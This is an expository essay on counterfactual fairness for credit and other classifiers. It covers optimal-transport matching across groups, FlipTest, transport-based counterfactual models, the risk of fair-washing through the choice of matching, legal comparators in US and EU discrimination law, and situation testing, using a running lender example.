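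The charge is serious for the question about the person, because the result depends on how we describe the applicant. The refused applicant's score of 52 is 0.2 standard deviations above group 0's mean. If the description contains the score, the closest profile in group 1 also has a 52, and the lender refuses. If it contains the position within the group, the closest profile is 0.2 standard deviations above group 1's mean, at a score of 62, and the lender approves. Both descriptions are accurate, and in both cases we change only the group. Choosing the second means deciding that applicants should keep their standing relative to their own group, which is part of what the applicant and the lender disagree about.

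A regulator could choose one description in advance and apply it to every lender. This would stop lenders from picking a convenient measure after seeing the results, but an applicant who rejected the regulator's view of fairness would have no reason to accept the verdict.

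## Matching people across groups by optimal transport

An auditor who decides that applicants should keep their standing within their own group can construct their counterparts from the lender's records. The auditor matches the members of one group with the members of the other and treats each person's match as their counterpart. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another over the least total distance, provides a rule for choosing the matches. The rule requires people's profiles, their groups and a measure of distance between profiles, but no causal model.

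### Pairing two groups at the least total distance

Textbooks often introduce optimal transport with a pile of sand that someone has to move to form a second pile of a given shape. A plan assigns each grain a place in the new pile, and its cost depends on how far the grains travel. An optimal plan has the lowest total cost. With two groups of people instead of two piles, a plan assigns each person in one group a partner in the other.

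Suppose three applicants in group 0 have scores of 40, 50 and 60, and three in group 1 have scores of 50, 60 and 70. We must pair each applicant with exactly one from the other group. We could pair them in order of score, or we could pair those with equal scores first and then match the remaining two.

| Score in group 0 | Partner's score, pairing in order | Partner's score, pairing equal scores first |
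|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 70 |
| 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Sum of squared differences | 300 | 900 |
| Sum of differences | 30 | 30 |

If the cost of pairing two people is the squared difference between their scores, pairing in order has the lowest total cost. If the cost is the plain difference, the two plans tie, so the choice of cost matters even in this small example.

Matching each person separately to the closest member of group 1 gives a different result. The applicants with scores of 40 and 50 would both be matched with the member who has a 50, and the applicant with a 60 would be matched with the member who has a 60. Nobody would be matched with the member who has a 70, and the counterparts' average score would be 53, although group 1's average is 60.

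For larger populations, we describe a plan by a coupling, a probability distribution over pairs (x, x′). The first members of the pairs must be distributed exactly like the first group, and the second members like the second group. Optimal transport picks the coupling with the lowest average cost c(x, x′). One person may have several partners with different probabilities, which is necessary if the groups differ in size.

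For a single score and a squared cost, the best plan always matches people at the same percentile. Our lender's two bell curves have the same width, so the plan adds 10 points to every group 0 score. The refused applicant's score of 52 is at the 58th percentile of group 0. The score at that percentile in group 1 is 62, so the lender approves the counterpart.

The average squared difference under this plan is 100. The reversal model's pairing also preserves both curves, but it matches a score of x with 110 − x, which gives an average squared difference of 500. Leaving every score unchanged would reduce the difference to 0, but that plan isn't allowed because the counterparts would average 50 instead of 60.

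### FlipTest

In *FlipTest*, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) were apparently the first to use optimal transport to test classifiers for discrimination. They wanted to construct counterparts without a causal model. They also worried that changing one field can produce an unrealistic profile, on which a classifier's output may be unreliable. Transport avoids unrealistic profiles because the counterparts resemble real members of the other group.

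To test a hiring model, for example, they match women with men and run the model on both members of each pair. The women who receive a different decision from their counterparts form the "flipset". It has a positive part, the hired women whose counterparts were rejected, and a negative part, the rejected women whose counterparts were hired. A "transparency report" then ranks the features by how much, and how consistently, the women in each part differ from their counterparts.

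Black and colleagues measured cost by adding up the absolute differences in all the features and squaring the total. Exact matches changed drastically with the sample of people and are undefined for anyone outside it, so the researchers trained a neural network to approximate the matching. To see how much noise this added, they matched two samples of 10,000 from identical distributions, where nobody's decision should change if the samples are large enough. The two parts of the flipset contained 167 and 148 people.

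One experiment used Chicago arrest records collected to predict who would be involved in a violent crime. Its classifier was deliberately biased, relying on age and on previous narcotics arrests, which are correlated with race. It marked 3,683 Black people as high-risk, and 1,290 of them had white counterparts whom it marked as low-risk. Of the 37,877 Black people it marked as low-risk, only 4 had high-risk counterparts. Narcotics arrests came first in the transparency report, so the test detected the planted bias.

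Another experiment used artificial data on job applicants with two features, work experience and hair length. The model had been trained to hire men and women at equal rates, and it hired 27% of the men and 30% of the women. Among 10,000 women, 1,215 were hired but their male counterparts were not, and 715 were rejected but their male counterparts were hired. The rejected women tended to have shorter hair and more work experience than the average woman. The model had raised the hiring rate for women by rewarding long hair, which could not be seen from the overall rates.

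Some of these reversals must be due to the approximate matching. In an exact matching, the two numbers would differ by the difference in hires, which was about 300, but the reported numbers differ by 500.

They also compared their matching with Kusner and colleagues' causal model of the law-school data, using a classifier that predicted whether each student would finish the first year in the top half of the class. According to the causal model, 811 Black students with an unfavourable prediction would have had a favourable one if they had been white. Matching gave 835, and neither method found any reversals in the other direction. The close agreement is encouraging but not decisive. The classifier took race as an input and gave being Black a negative weight, and both methods changed that input, so any sensible choice of counterpart would have produced part of the agreement.

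The requirement that everyone have a partner can also produce strange comparisons. When Black and colleagues matched only people whose recorded risk was high, the classifier marked 102 Black people as low-risk and their white counterparts as high-risk. The comparison included 5,335 Black people but only 629 white people, and the white people were all quite young. The matching therefore had to pair some older Black people with younger white people, and the classifier relied heavily on age.

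Black and colleagues treat a flipset as a reason to investigate further, not as proof that the protected attribute caused the decisions. They also say the right comparison depends on the feature. If previous arrests are a strong indicator of reoffending, it makes sense to compare people with similar numbers of arrests, whereas matching compares people with similar positions in their groups. In our lender example, this is the disagreement over whether the applicant's counterpart should score 52 or 62.

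### From one person's closest world to a matching of everyone

Logicians approached the same problem starting from Lewis's account of counterfactuals. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, treated each possible profile as a world, as Liu and Lorini did, and looked for the smallest change to an applicant's profile that makes the antecedent true. They acknowledged that their simplest distance measure assumes that features are independent, which is usually false. Asher, De Lara and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Models for Fair and Adequate Explanations*, added models based on transport, in which one person can have several counterparts with different probabilities. Both papers are purely theoretical.

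De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2024), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, illustrate the problem with making the smallest change. If we change only the sex of a man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg, we get a woman of the same height and weight. The statement "If I were a woman, I would be 190 cm tall and weigh 85 kg" would then be true, but they consider it intuitively false because such a woman would be very unusual.

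They link optimal transport to Lewis's account of counterfactuals because optimal transport minimises the distance between matched people who differ in the protected attribute, which resembles looking for the most similar world where the antecedent is true. The counterparts are realistic because the matching must also reproduce the other group's distribution.

This requirement takes them further from Lewis than the comparison suggests, because each person's counterpart depends on everyone else in the records. Suppose our lender advertises in a richer area and the mean score in group 1 rises to 65. The refused applicant's counterpart now has a score of 67, although nothing has changed about the applicant or how employers treat either group. Lewis's truth condition gives no reason to think that what would have happened to one applicant depends on who else applied.

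De Lara and colleagues define a transport-based counterfactual model as a collection of couplings, one for each change from a group s to a group s′, that meets three conditions:

1. The people who change groups have the actual distribution of group s, and their counterparts have the actual distribution of group s′.
2. If s and s′ are the same group, everyone is their own counterpart.
3. Changing back from s′ to s reverses the pairs.

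The second condition resembles Lewis's centering. The third has no equivalent in his account, where one world can be closest to another without the reverse being true. In the example with six applicants, the closest match for the group 0 member with a 40 was the group 1 member with a 50, whose own closest match was the group 0 member with a 50.

The definition doesn't require the lowest cost, so optimal transport is only one way to satisfy it. De Lara and colleagues favour optimal transport with squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences between two people's features. If the features are continuous and their variances are finite, only one plan has the lowest cost, and it gives each person a single counterpart.

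"Counterfactual fairness without interventions" applies optimal transport to the heights and weights of 260 women and 247 men. The estimated map matches Bob, who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg, to a counterpart who is 177 cm tall and weighs 59 kg. Keeping each man's height percentile and weight percentile separately produced combinations of height and weight that were not representative of the women in the data.

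With several features, the units affect the matching. Suppose each group has two applicants, described by income and years in their current job.

| Applicant | Group | Income | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $30,000 | 10 |
| B | 0 | $40,000 | 2 |
| C | 1 | $35,000 | 3 |
| D | 1 | $45,000 | 11 |

If we measure income in thousands of dollars, the transport cost is 180 for matching A with C and B with D, and 252 for matching A with D and B with C. A's counterpart is therefore C, who earns $35,000. If we measure income in tens of thousands, the costs are 130.5 and 4.5, so A's counterpart is D, who earns $45,000. A lender that required an income of $40,000 could refuse C and approve D, so the choice of units could change whether A's counterpart gets the loan. Rescaling every feature to the same spread removes the dependence on units, but it is also a decision about how much each feature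 should count. Our lender avoids the problem only because it uses a single score.

### When the match is the causal counterpart

De Lara and colleagues also proved that optimal transport sometimes finds the same counterpart as an intervention on a structural causal model. For continuous features with finite variance and a causal graph without cycles, these conditions are sufficient:

- **No hidden common cause:** the background variables behind the protected attribute are independent of those behind the other features.
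- **Nothing upstream:** none of the other features affects the protected attribute.
- **Invertible equations:** within each group, different backgrounds always produce different features, so that we can infer a person's background exactly.
- **A gradient of a convex function:** the map from each person to their causal counterpart has this mathematical form.

A convex function curves upward like a bowl, and its gradient lists its slopes in each direction. With one feature, the last condition means that changing groups never reverses the order of two people. With several features, it means that exchanging counterparts among any set of people never lowers the total squared distance.

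The proof is short. The first two conditions ensure that the causal counterparts have the same distribution as the actual members of the other group, so the causal map is one of the allowed plans. The third ensures that each person has exactly one causal counterpart. By a known theorem about optimal transport, only one allowed plan is the gradient of a convex function, and that plan is optimal. So if the causal map is such a gradient, it is the optimal plan.

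Here is how the conditions apply to the three explanations of our lender's records.

| Explanation | Causal counterpart of a score x | For the refused applicant | Does optimal transport find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift model | x + 10 | 62 | Yes |
| Reversal model | 110 − x | 58 | No, because the order is reversed |
| Advertising | x | 52 | No, because group and background are related among applicants |

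Since the records are the same in all three cases, optimal transport always gives a score of 62. An auditor who relies on it is therefore assuming something like the shift model.

De Lara and colleagues acknowledge that the first two conditions are untestable, but think they hold in almost all fairness problems because a person's race or sex presumably has no observable causes. This argument overlooks shared causes and the selection of people into the data. Rho and colleagues analyzed COMPAS and attributed the whole racial gap in scores to shared causes. If they are right, matching Black with white defendants would suggest that race has large effects on scores, even though intervening on race would have none.

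The conditions hold for a useful class of models, including linear models with additive background terms. In these models, changing groups adds the same amounts to everyone's features, and optimal transport recovers those amounts. This helps to explain why FlipTest and the causal model gave such similar results for the law-school data. De Lara and colleagues compared optimal transport with a linear causal model of the same data, using 800 students from each group to estimate the matching. The two methods produced similar counterparts near the centre of the data but not at the edges. The causal model gave some students grade averages above 4.0, the highest possible, while the matching was poor for students with unusual combinations of grades and test scores.

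They also give a case that satisfies every condition except the last:

X₁ = U₁ and X₂ = S·X₁² + U₂,

where the group S is independent of the backgrounds U₁ and U₂. Moving someone from group 0 to group 1 leaves X₁ alone and adds X₁² to X₂, so a person with features (x₁, x₂) has the causal counterpart (x₁, x₂ + x₁²).

This map can't be a gradient. In a gradient, the rate at which the first output changes with x₂ equals the rate at which the second output changes with x₁. Here the first rate is 0 and the second is 2x₁.

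Two people from group 0 show what goes wrong. Ana has features (3, 0) and Ben has features (2, 2).

| | Causal counterpart | Squared distance | Counterpart after an exchange | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (3, 9) | 81 | (2, 6) | 37 |
| Ben | (2, 6) | 16 | (3, 9) | 50 |
| Total | | 97 | | 87 |

Exchanging Ana's and Ben's causal counterparts lowers the total transport cost, so optimal transport can't match both of them correctly. If a lender approved everyone whose X₂ was at least 8, it would approve Ana's causal counterpart and refuse Ben's. After the exchange, it would refuse Ana's counterpart and approve Ben's.

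Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic combine optimal transport with a causal graph in a method they call sequential transport, which matches one feature at a time in causal order. This solves our case. We match X₁ first, and since its distribution is the same in both groups, Ana keeps her 3. We then compare her X₂ only with the X₂ of people whose X₁ is also 3. Among these people, X₂ is 9 points higher in group 1 than in Ana's group at every percentile, so her counterpart is (3, 9). But we have to know that X₁ comes causally before X₂.

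### Matching patients over time

*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends matching by percentile to repeated decisions. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from data which sequence of decisions leads to the best results over time. The motivating example is PowerED, a study of patients at risk of misusing opioid painkillers. Each week for 12 weeks, a program used information such as patients' pain reports to decide whether each patient would get a short automated call, a longer automated call or a call from a counsellor. Earlier research suggests that Hispanic American patients often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, so a program might underestimate their pain and give them fewer calls from counsellors.

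Their method estimates what each patient would have reported as a member of another group:

1. For the first week, it finds the percentile of the patient's report within the patient's own group and takes the report at the same percentile of the other group.
2. For each later week, it finds the patient's percentile among similar people in the same group, meaning those with the same condition and treatment the week before. It then takes the same percentile in the other group, among people with the same treatment whose previous condition matches the patient's counterfactual one.
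3. It does the same for the rewards, which measure how well each decision turned out.

The program then learns from records that contain each patient's estimated condition in every group, along with rewards averaged across the groups. These records should contain no information about the patient's own group except through estimation errors.

Zhang and colleagues prove that matching by percentile recovers the true counterfactuals if each measurement and reward is strictly increasing in a single unobserved number in every group. They point out that this assumption is weaker than the usual one, that the unobserved part is added on, because it lets a patient's background matter more in one group than in another. They also assume that the protected attribute has no observed causes.

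Our shift model meets their assumption, but the reversal model doesn't, because a higher U lowers scores in group 1. The assumption therefore excludes the reversal model by stipulation, although the lender's records can't rule it out. Zhang and colleagues are open about this, since they start from a causal model and use matching to calculate its counterfactuals without estimating all its equations.

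### Training classifiers to treat matched people alike

Once we have chosen a matching, we can define fairness in terms of it. De Lara and colleagues call a classifier h counterfactually fair with respect to a matching if

h(x, s) = h(x′, s′)

for every matched pair (x, s) and (x′, s′), ignoring exceptions of probability zero. If the matching comes from a causal model with no hidden common cause and nothing upstream of the protected attribute, this is the same as Kusner and colleagues' definition.

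They also developed a way to train predictors towards this standard. The training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, which is a weight times the average squared difference between matched people's predictions. They tested it on four datasets, with weights from 0.0001 to 10 and ten random training and test splits of each dataset.

| Dataset | What they predicted | Groups | Training records |
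|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | Whether income exceeds $50,000 | Women and men | 32,724 |
| COMPAS court records | Whether a defendant reoffends | Black and white | 4,120 |
| Law school | First-year grades | Black and white | 13,109 |
| Communities and Crimes | Rate of violent crime | Majority-Black communities and others | 1,335 |

For each classifier, they measured the share of people who got the same decision as at least 90% of their counterparts, weighted by probability. For numerical predictions, they allowed a small difference. Larger penalties raised this share on all four datasets but lowered accuracy. Larger penalties also tended to bring the groups' predictions closer together overall. An existing method that aims directly at statistical parity lost less accuracy for the same level of parity, but was generally worse at treating matched people alike.

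These results show that the training works, but not that the counterparts are right, because the same kind of matching supplied the counterparts for both training and testing. De Lara and colleagues also assume that, in every dataset, none of the other features affects the protected attribute. This is hard to accept for the data on communities, because jobs and housing costs affect who lives where.

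The law-school data allowed a partly independent check. Predictors were trained with the transport counterparts, then tested on how much their predictions differed for counterparts from the linear causal model. Unfairness was almost identical whether measured with the transport or the causal counterparts, and both measures fell as the penalty grew. The predictions still varied, so the predictors were not just giving everyone the same grade. But this causal model belongs to the class for which the theorem guarantees agreement, so the check doesn't show what would happen if the model were false.

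### Any classifier with equal approval rates can pass

De Lara and colleagues proved two results that together limit what an auditor can conclude from a passed test. First, a classifier that passes under even one matching must satisfy statistical parity. If the classifier treats both members of every pair alike, the share of pairs whose group 0 member is approved equals the share whose group 1 member is approved. These shares are the two groups' approval rates, because a matching preserves both groups' distributions.

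The second result is that any classifier that satisfies parity passes under some matching. Suppose it approves a proportion p of each group, where p is between 0 and 1. We match each approved person in group 0 at random with the approved people in group 1, and each refused person at random with the refused people. In symbols, if μ₀ and μ₁ are the two groups' distributions, the coupling is

dπ(x, x′) = [1{both approved}/p + 1{both refused}/(1 − p)] dμ₀(x) dμ₁(x′),

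where each 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Both groups keep their distributions because the approved and refused parts have the same sizes in each group. Every pair gets the same decision, so the classifier passes.

If a lender may choose the matching, it can therefore pass the test exactly when its approval rates are equal across groups. Like Rosenblatt and Witter's argument that parity amounts to counterfactual fairness, this construction works by defining the counterfactual in terms of the decisions the auditor wanted to test.

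A lender could use this freedom to hide open discrimination. Suppose it approves members of group 0 who score at least 50 and members of group 1 who score at most 60. It approves half of each group but rewards high scores in one and low scores in the other. If we match people at the same percentile, the two people in each pair get opposite decisions, except those exactly at the cut-off. But if we match each score x with 110 − x, the lender treats every pair alike and passes. This matching satisfies all three conditions in the definition of a transport-based counterfactual model.

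Requiring the lender to use the matching with the lowest total cost doesn't stop it from hiding discrimination unless someone else chooses the cost function. The lender could set the cost of a pair at 0 if both people get the same decision and at 1 if they don't. The matching that hides the discrimination would then have a total cost of 0, so it would be optimal. De Lara and colleagues warn about this kind of "fair-washing" and say that practitioners must be able to justify their matching unless legal experts impose one.

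If a regulator fixes the matching in advance, the test checks for more than parity. In FlipTest, equal approval rates guarantee only that the positive and negative parts of the flipset are the same size. If both parts are large, they can reveal unequal treatment that cancels out in the overall rates, as it nearly did with the hiring model that rewarded long hair.

Our original lender approves 16% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, so it fails under every matching. At least 34% of group 0 must have counterparts who get a different decision, but the matching determines who these people are.

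| Matching | Members of group 0 whose counterparts get a different decision | Share of group 0 | Does this include the refused applicant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same percentile, as in optimal transport | Those who score from 50 to 60 | 34% | Yes |
| Reversed percentile | Those who score up to 50, or at least 60 | 66% | No |
| Approved counterparts for those already approved and for the lowest scorers | Those who score below about 46 | 34% | No |

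The last matching affects as few people as optimal transport does, but it assigns the approved counterparts to people who scored lower than the refused applicant. It looks contrived, and a court would probably reject it. The reversed matching is harder to dismiss, because it is correct if the reversal model is true.

Even if the lender fails under every matching, it may not violate counterfactual fairness in Kusner and colleagues' sense. If its advertising explains the gap, the lender is counterfactually fair but still fails, because under every matching the counterparts of group 0 have group 1's higher scores.

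## Choosing a comparator when testing a deployed classifier

Someone who complains about a refused loan, whom lawyers call the complainant, needs only one comparison that a court will accept, not a match for everyone in the lender's records. The comparator is the person or profile with whom the court compares the complainant. If the comparator got a better decision, the complainant has some evidence of discrimination. Our refused applicant could choose a member of group 1 who scored 52, whom the lender would also refuse, or one who scored 62, whom it would approve.

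### What courts compare

In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether an employer who dismisses someone for being gay or transgender does so "because of" sex, which Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids. The court used the but-for test, which changes one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. It imagined two employees, both attracted to men, whom the employer sees as alike in every important way except their sex. If the employer dismisses only the man, he would have kept his job as a woman, so his sex is a but-for cause of the dismissal, even if there were other causes.

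Justice Samuel Alito's dissent added two more employees, a woman attracted to women and a man attracted to women. If the employer dismisses the gay man and the gay woman, the two share an orientation but not a sex. The majority kept "attracted to men" fixed when it changed the man's sex, whereas Alito thought the relevant trait was attraction to one's own sex. Both descriptions fit the same man. We had the same problem with the refused applicant, because their score of 52 is also 0.2 standard deviations above group 0's mean.

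The majority hypothetically changed the employee's sex at the time of the decision and didn't ask how his life would have gone if he had been born female. This resembles the attribute-flip test, but the legal test isn't equivalent to that test or any other formal definition. Under Title VII, an employee can also prove a violation by showing that sex was a motivating factor, even if the employer would have made the same decision without it.

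Employees alleging discrimination often point to a real colleague whom the employer treated better. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* describes the American standard, under which this colleague must be "similarly situated". It quotes a 2019 federal appeals court decision, which held that a plaintiff and her comparator must be alike in all material respects. The parties must still argue about which respects are material.

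European law also allows a hypothetical comparator. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar definition and requires that the two people's circumstances not differ materially. According to its explanatory notes, the Act also protects people wrongly believed to have a protected characteristic, so a claim can rest on what the decision-maker believed about a person as well as on what the person really was.

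Indirect discrimination, by contrast, concerns an apparently neutral rule that puts a group at a disadvantage. In Essop v Home Office (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants passed a promotion test less often than others, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the difference, but the employer could still try to justify the test.

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, divide a discrimination claim under EU law into four elements: the treatment is on certain grounds, those grounds are a protected characteristic, there is evidence of less favourable treatment, and there is no objective justification. The comparator helps provide the evidence. If that evidence is strong enough to create a presumption of discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the defendant. In principle, a defendant can't justify direct discrimination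 but can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate goal.

A court would probably treat our applicant's score as a material circumstance. The comparator for a direct claim would then also have a score of 52, and the claim would fail. An indirect claim could start from the approval rates of 16% and 50%, and the lender would have to justify its cut-off, perhaps by showing that the score predicts repayment. Neither claim requires knowing whether the applicant would have scored 62 or 58 in group 1.

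### Ordinary and adjusted comparators

Alvarez and Ruggieri think that testing should sometimes use a comparator who differs from the complainant in more than the protected attribute. Their example is Clara, whose university denied her tenure because she had published only 12 papers. Mike, who also has 12 papers, was denied tenure too, while Vincent, who has 18, received it. Clara is a mother, and research suggests that parenthood reduces female academics' publications more than male academics'. If we think she would have published 18 papers without this effect, Vincent is the better comparator.

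Mike is a *ceteris paribus* ("all else being equal") comparator, which I'll call ordinary. Vincent is a *mutatis mutandis* ("with the appropriate adjustments") comparator, which I'll call adjusted. Let x be the complainant's features, a their protected attribute, and x′ and a′ the comparator's. An ordinary comparator satisfies

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and a ≠ a′,

where d is a distance and ε is the largest difference we accept. An adjusted comparator satisfies

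d(g(x, a), x′) ≤ ε and a ≠ a′,

where g is a model that removes the attribute's effects from the complainant's features. Here is what this means for the refused applicant.

| Explanation of the records | Ordinary comparator | Adjusted comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Shift model | 52, refuse | 62, approve |
| Reversal model | 52, refuse | 58, refuse |
| Advertising | 52, refuse | 52, refuse |

Alvarez and Ruggieri don't claim that the adjusted comparator is always better. The ordinary one is useful for finding direct discrimination and is sometimes the only one available. They see the adjusted comparator partly as a target for the kind of equality that EU law should pursue, but using it to show what would have happened requires different support. If motherhood reduces an academic's output by three papers, Clara's comparator has 15, and the university's promotion of someone with 18 doesn't show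 whether it would have promoted someone with 15.

### Does discrimination require a counterfactual difference?

Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023), in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*, argue that something like the adjusted comparison is part of the concept of discrimination. They hold that a process discriminates wrongfully against someone only if that person would have had a different chance of the same treatment in some nearby world where they belonged to another socially salient group. A group is socially salient if perceived membership in it matters in many areas of social life.

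A "nearby world" here means a world with the same background variables and causal relations as ours. This is the interventional counterfactual in the vocabulary of possible worlds, although the phrase sounds like Lewis.

Two of their examples support the condition. In one, a company buys machines that only people at least 1.75 m tall can operate, and many women have to leave. A woman who lost her job would have been more likely to keep it if she had been a man, because sex affects height. In the other, a parole algorithm in an imaginary country uses age, the only thing that affects reoffending there. Men and women have different age distributions, so they get parole at different rates, but changing a prisoner's sex wouldn't change their age. Loi and colleagues say that only the company discriminates, although the parole system might be unfair in some other way.

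*Counterfactual fairness without interventions* doesn't claim that a counterfactual difference is enough to show discrimination. In an example from the philosopher Clinton Castro, Simon fails a language test for a job that requires Spanish. He would have passed if he had been Hispanic, but the employer hasn't treated him unfairly. This is a counterexample to counterfactual fairness as a definition of fairness, but not to the claim that a counterfactual difference is necessary for discrimination.

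The advertising story resembles the parole case, so our lender wouldn't be discriminating. The condition holds in the shift model, and it's fairly easy to satisfy because any difference in probability counts. The refused applicant's actual chance of approval is zero, so even a small chance in group 1 would be enough. If scores in the two groups had a correlation of −0.9, the counterpart would still have a 34% chance of approval. Only the exact reversal model, where the counterpart certainly scores 58, rules out the applicant's complaint.

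One objection concerns mistaken beliefs. Hans, a sexist German employer, rejects an Italian man called Andrea because he thinks Andrea is a woman. If Andrea had been a woman with the same application, Hans would have rejected her too, so the condition isn't met. Loi and colleagues accept this and say Hans wronged Andrea in a failed attempt to discriminate against a woman. I find this hard to accept as an account of discrimination in general, and it conflicts with the explanatory notes to the Equality Act.

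A woman called Andrea seems to pose a worse problem. If she had been a man and kept her name, Hans would still have rejected her, so the condition would miss an obvious case of sexism. They reply that names would still indicate sex in the nearby worlds. Her parents would probably have called a boy something like Markus, and Hans would have been more likely to hire him. This reply works because we know how sex affects German names. We can't use it for our applicant because we don't know how group membership affects the applicant's score.

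Loi and colleagues also respond to the constructivist objection. They concede that some injustices appear only when we compare our society with a very different one, but they don't call these discrimination, partly because they think discrimination must stay connected to people's responsibility for particular decisions.

Even if discrimination is defined by a counterfactual, courts needn't make complainants prove that counterfactual. The claimants in *Essop* couldn't have proved it. A court can shift the burden of proof once the group disadvantage is clear, and leave the lender to explain the disadvantage.

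### Situation testing

A single comparator might be unusual, so courts often want evidence of a pattern. Situation testing, which Binh Luong Thanh, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini adapted for decision records in 2011, compares several people from each group:

1. Choose a distance between profiles. A common one averages the differences in all the features, after dividing each numerical difference by that feature's range.
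2. Find the k members of the complainant's own group who are closest to the complainant. This is the control group.
3. Find the k members of the other group who are closest to the complainant. This is the test group.
4. Calculate Δp = p_c − p_t, where p_c and p_t are the shares of the control and test groups that were refused.
5. Check whether the difference is statistically significant. At the 5% level, it is if Δp − 1.645√[(p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t))/k] is above zero, or above whatever difference the court tolerates.

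Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, change only the third step. They use a structural causal model to calculate the complainant's counterpart, then find the k members of the other group who are closest to that counterpart. In their example, a woman with a salary of $35,000 and about $7,000 in her account has a male counterpart with $50,796 and $13,852. The lender approves people whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. The counterpart's total is about $120,000, so he would also be rejected, which shows that an adjusted comparison doesn't guarantee a finding of discrimination.

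With enough records, situation testing gives our refused applicant a Δp of 0, because the lender refuses everyone in either group who scores about 52. In the counterfactual version, the test group scores about 62 under the shift model, which gives a Δp of 1, and about 58 under the reversal model, which gives a Δp of 0.

The method uses the causal model only to calculate the counterpart, but that step accounts for the whole difference between the two methods. Alvarez and Ruggieri assume that there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and that each variable's background factor is added to the effect of its causes. The last assumption excludes the reversal model. They don't consider these assumptions essential to the method. They want experts and the people affected to agree on a model, and accept that it won't be the only possible view. But a bank facing a lawsuit has little reason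 to agree to a model that would hurt its case.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* tests both methods on artificial loan data and on the law-school data that Kusner and colleagues used. The loan data describe 5,000 applicants, including 1,712 women, and being a woman lowers a person's salary and balance. An earlier version with the same title, by Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), reports refusal rates of 60.9% for women and 39.2% for men. If the women had been men, their refusal rate would have been 38.7%.

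The law student test applies an invented admissions rule that uses grades and LSAT scores, with a cut-off based on a top school's typical entry requirements. The rule admits 505 people, made up of 2.58% of white applicants and 0.94% of the others. The table shows how many people each method flagged, with the statistically significant cases in brackets.

| Data and attribute | k | Situation testing | Counterfactual version |
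|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, sex | 15 | 55 (44) | 288 (272) |
| Loans, sex | 250 | 204 (148) | 534 (519) |
| Law school, race | 15 | 33 (28) | 256 (244) |
| Law school, race | 250 | 78 (61) | 503 (494) |
| Law school, sex | 15 | 77 (57) | 78 (43) |
| Law school, sex | 250 | 484 (366) | 493 (341) |

Alvarez and Ruggieri conclude that the counterfactual version of situation testing uncovers more discrimination, but its higher counts mostly reflect the causal model's assumptions. It flags many more people than situation testing when the model gives the attribute a large effect, as it does for sex in the loan data and for race in the law-school data. The fitted law-school model gives sex only a weak effect, and there the two methods flag similar numbers, with situation testing finding more significant cases of sex discrimination at k = 15 and k = 250. We therefore can't use the higher counts as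 evidence that the causal model is right.

A higher count can also include people who have no grounds for complaint. In the loan data, we know the true counterparts, and 376 women were refused who would have been approved as men. When Alvarez and Ruggieri included each woman and her counterpart in the groups, the method flagged all 376 at k = 15, along with 44 others. The reported averages imply that the lender had approved all 44. The method flagged them because the lender had refused some of the women with similar finances.

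Alvarez and Ruggieri consider it an advantage that the method can find discrimination where a classifier is counterfactually fair to the individual, because a court wants to know whether a case is representative. That makes sense for a human loan officer, whose decisions may vary from day to day. A fixed classifier always gives the same answer for the same input, so the neighbours' results show a pattern among similar people but add nothing to what we know about the decision on this individual.

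The choice of k affects what the test measures. As k grows, the control and test groups expand until they contain everyone, and Δp becomes the gap in refusal rates. For our lender, Δp would then be 34 points for every member of group 0, including those who got loans. An auditor who can choose k after seeing the results can therefore move gradually from testing one person's treatment to testing statistical parity. Traditional situation testing often uses groups of 30, but the method doesn't require that number.

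A complainant who belongs to two protected groups can also choose between testing for each group separately and testing for the combination. At k = 15, only 8 of the roughly 1,800 non-white women in the law-school data were flagged by both the test for race and the test for sex. When Alvarez and Ruggieri treated non-white women as a single group and compared them with everyone else, the counterfactual version flagged 130. Most of the additional women showed a large difference in the test for race but almost none in the test for sex, so a court that required both separate tests to succeed would reject their claims.

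### Matching loan applicants on their finances

An auditor without a causal model can compare someone with a real person in the other group who has similar finances. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, tried this on artificial data, German credit records, census data and American mortgage applications from 2024. They matched each person with the member of the other group who had the same recorded outcome and the most similar financial features, such as income and loan amount in the mortgage data. They explicitly don't claim that the matches are causally valid.

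Popoola and Sheppard used the pairs to test whether a model relies on the same features for both people, even when it gives them the same decision. Integrated gradients divides a model's output among the features by tracking how the output changes as the input moves from an average profile to the person's actual one. They compared the resulting divisions for the two people on a scale from 0 (the same proportions) to 1 (exactly opposite). A neural network trained without a fairness constraint averaged 0.56 on the German data and 0.48 on the census data. When they trained the network to reduce this difference, the averages fell to 0.21 and 0.08. On the mortgage data, the existing methods scored about 0.36 to 0.40 and their method scored 0.26.

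Popoola and Sheppard call it hidden bias when a model gives two matched people the same decision for different reasons. But a model can get a high score on their measure while applying one formula to everyone. Suppose a lender adds up two standardised features with equal weights. One applicant is 0.1 standard deviations above average on the first feature and average on the second, while their match is the reverse. Both get the same total, yet the pair scores 0.71 because different features account for their distance from the average. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences between matched people can raise the score and say that good matches limit the problem, but these two applicants are already a very good match.

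The choice of financial features also affects the result. Popoola and Sheppard exclude strong proxies such as zip codes but include age in the German data, although age is often a protected attribute itself. If employers underpay one group, matching mortgage applicants on income keeps the effect of that underpayment in the comparison, as an ordinary comparator does.

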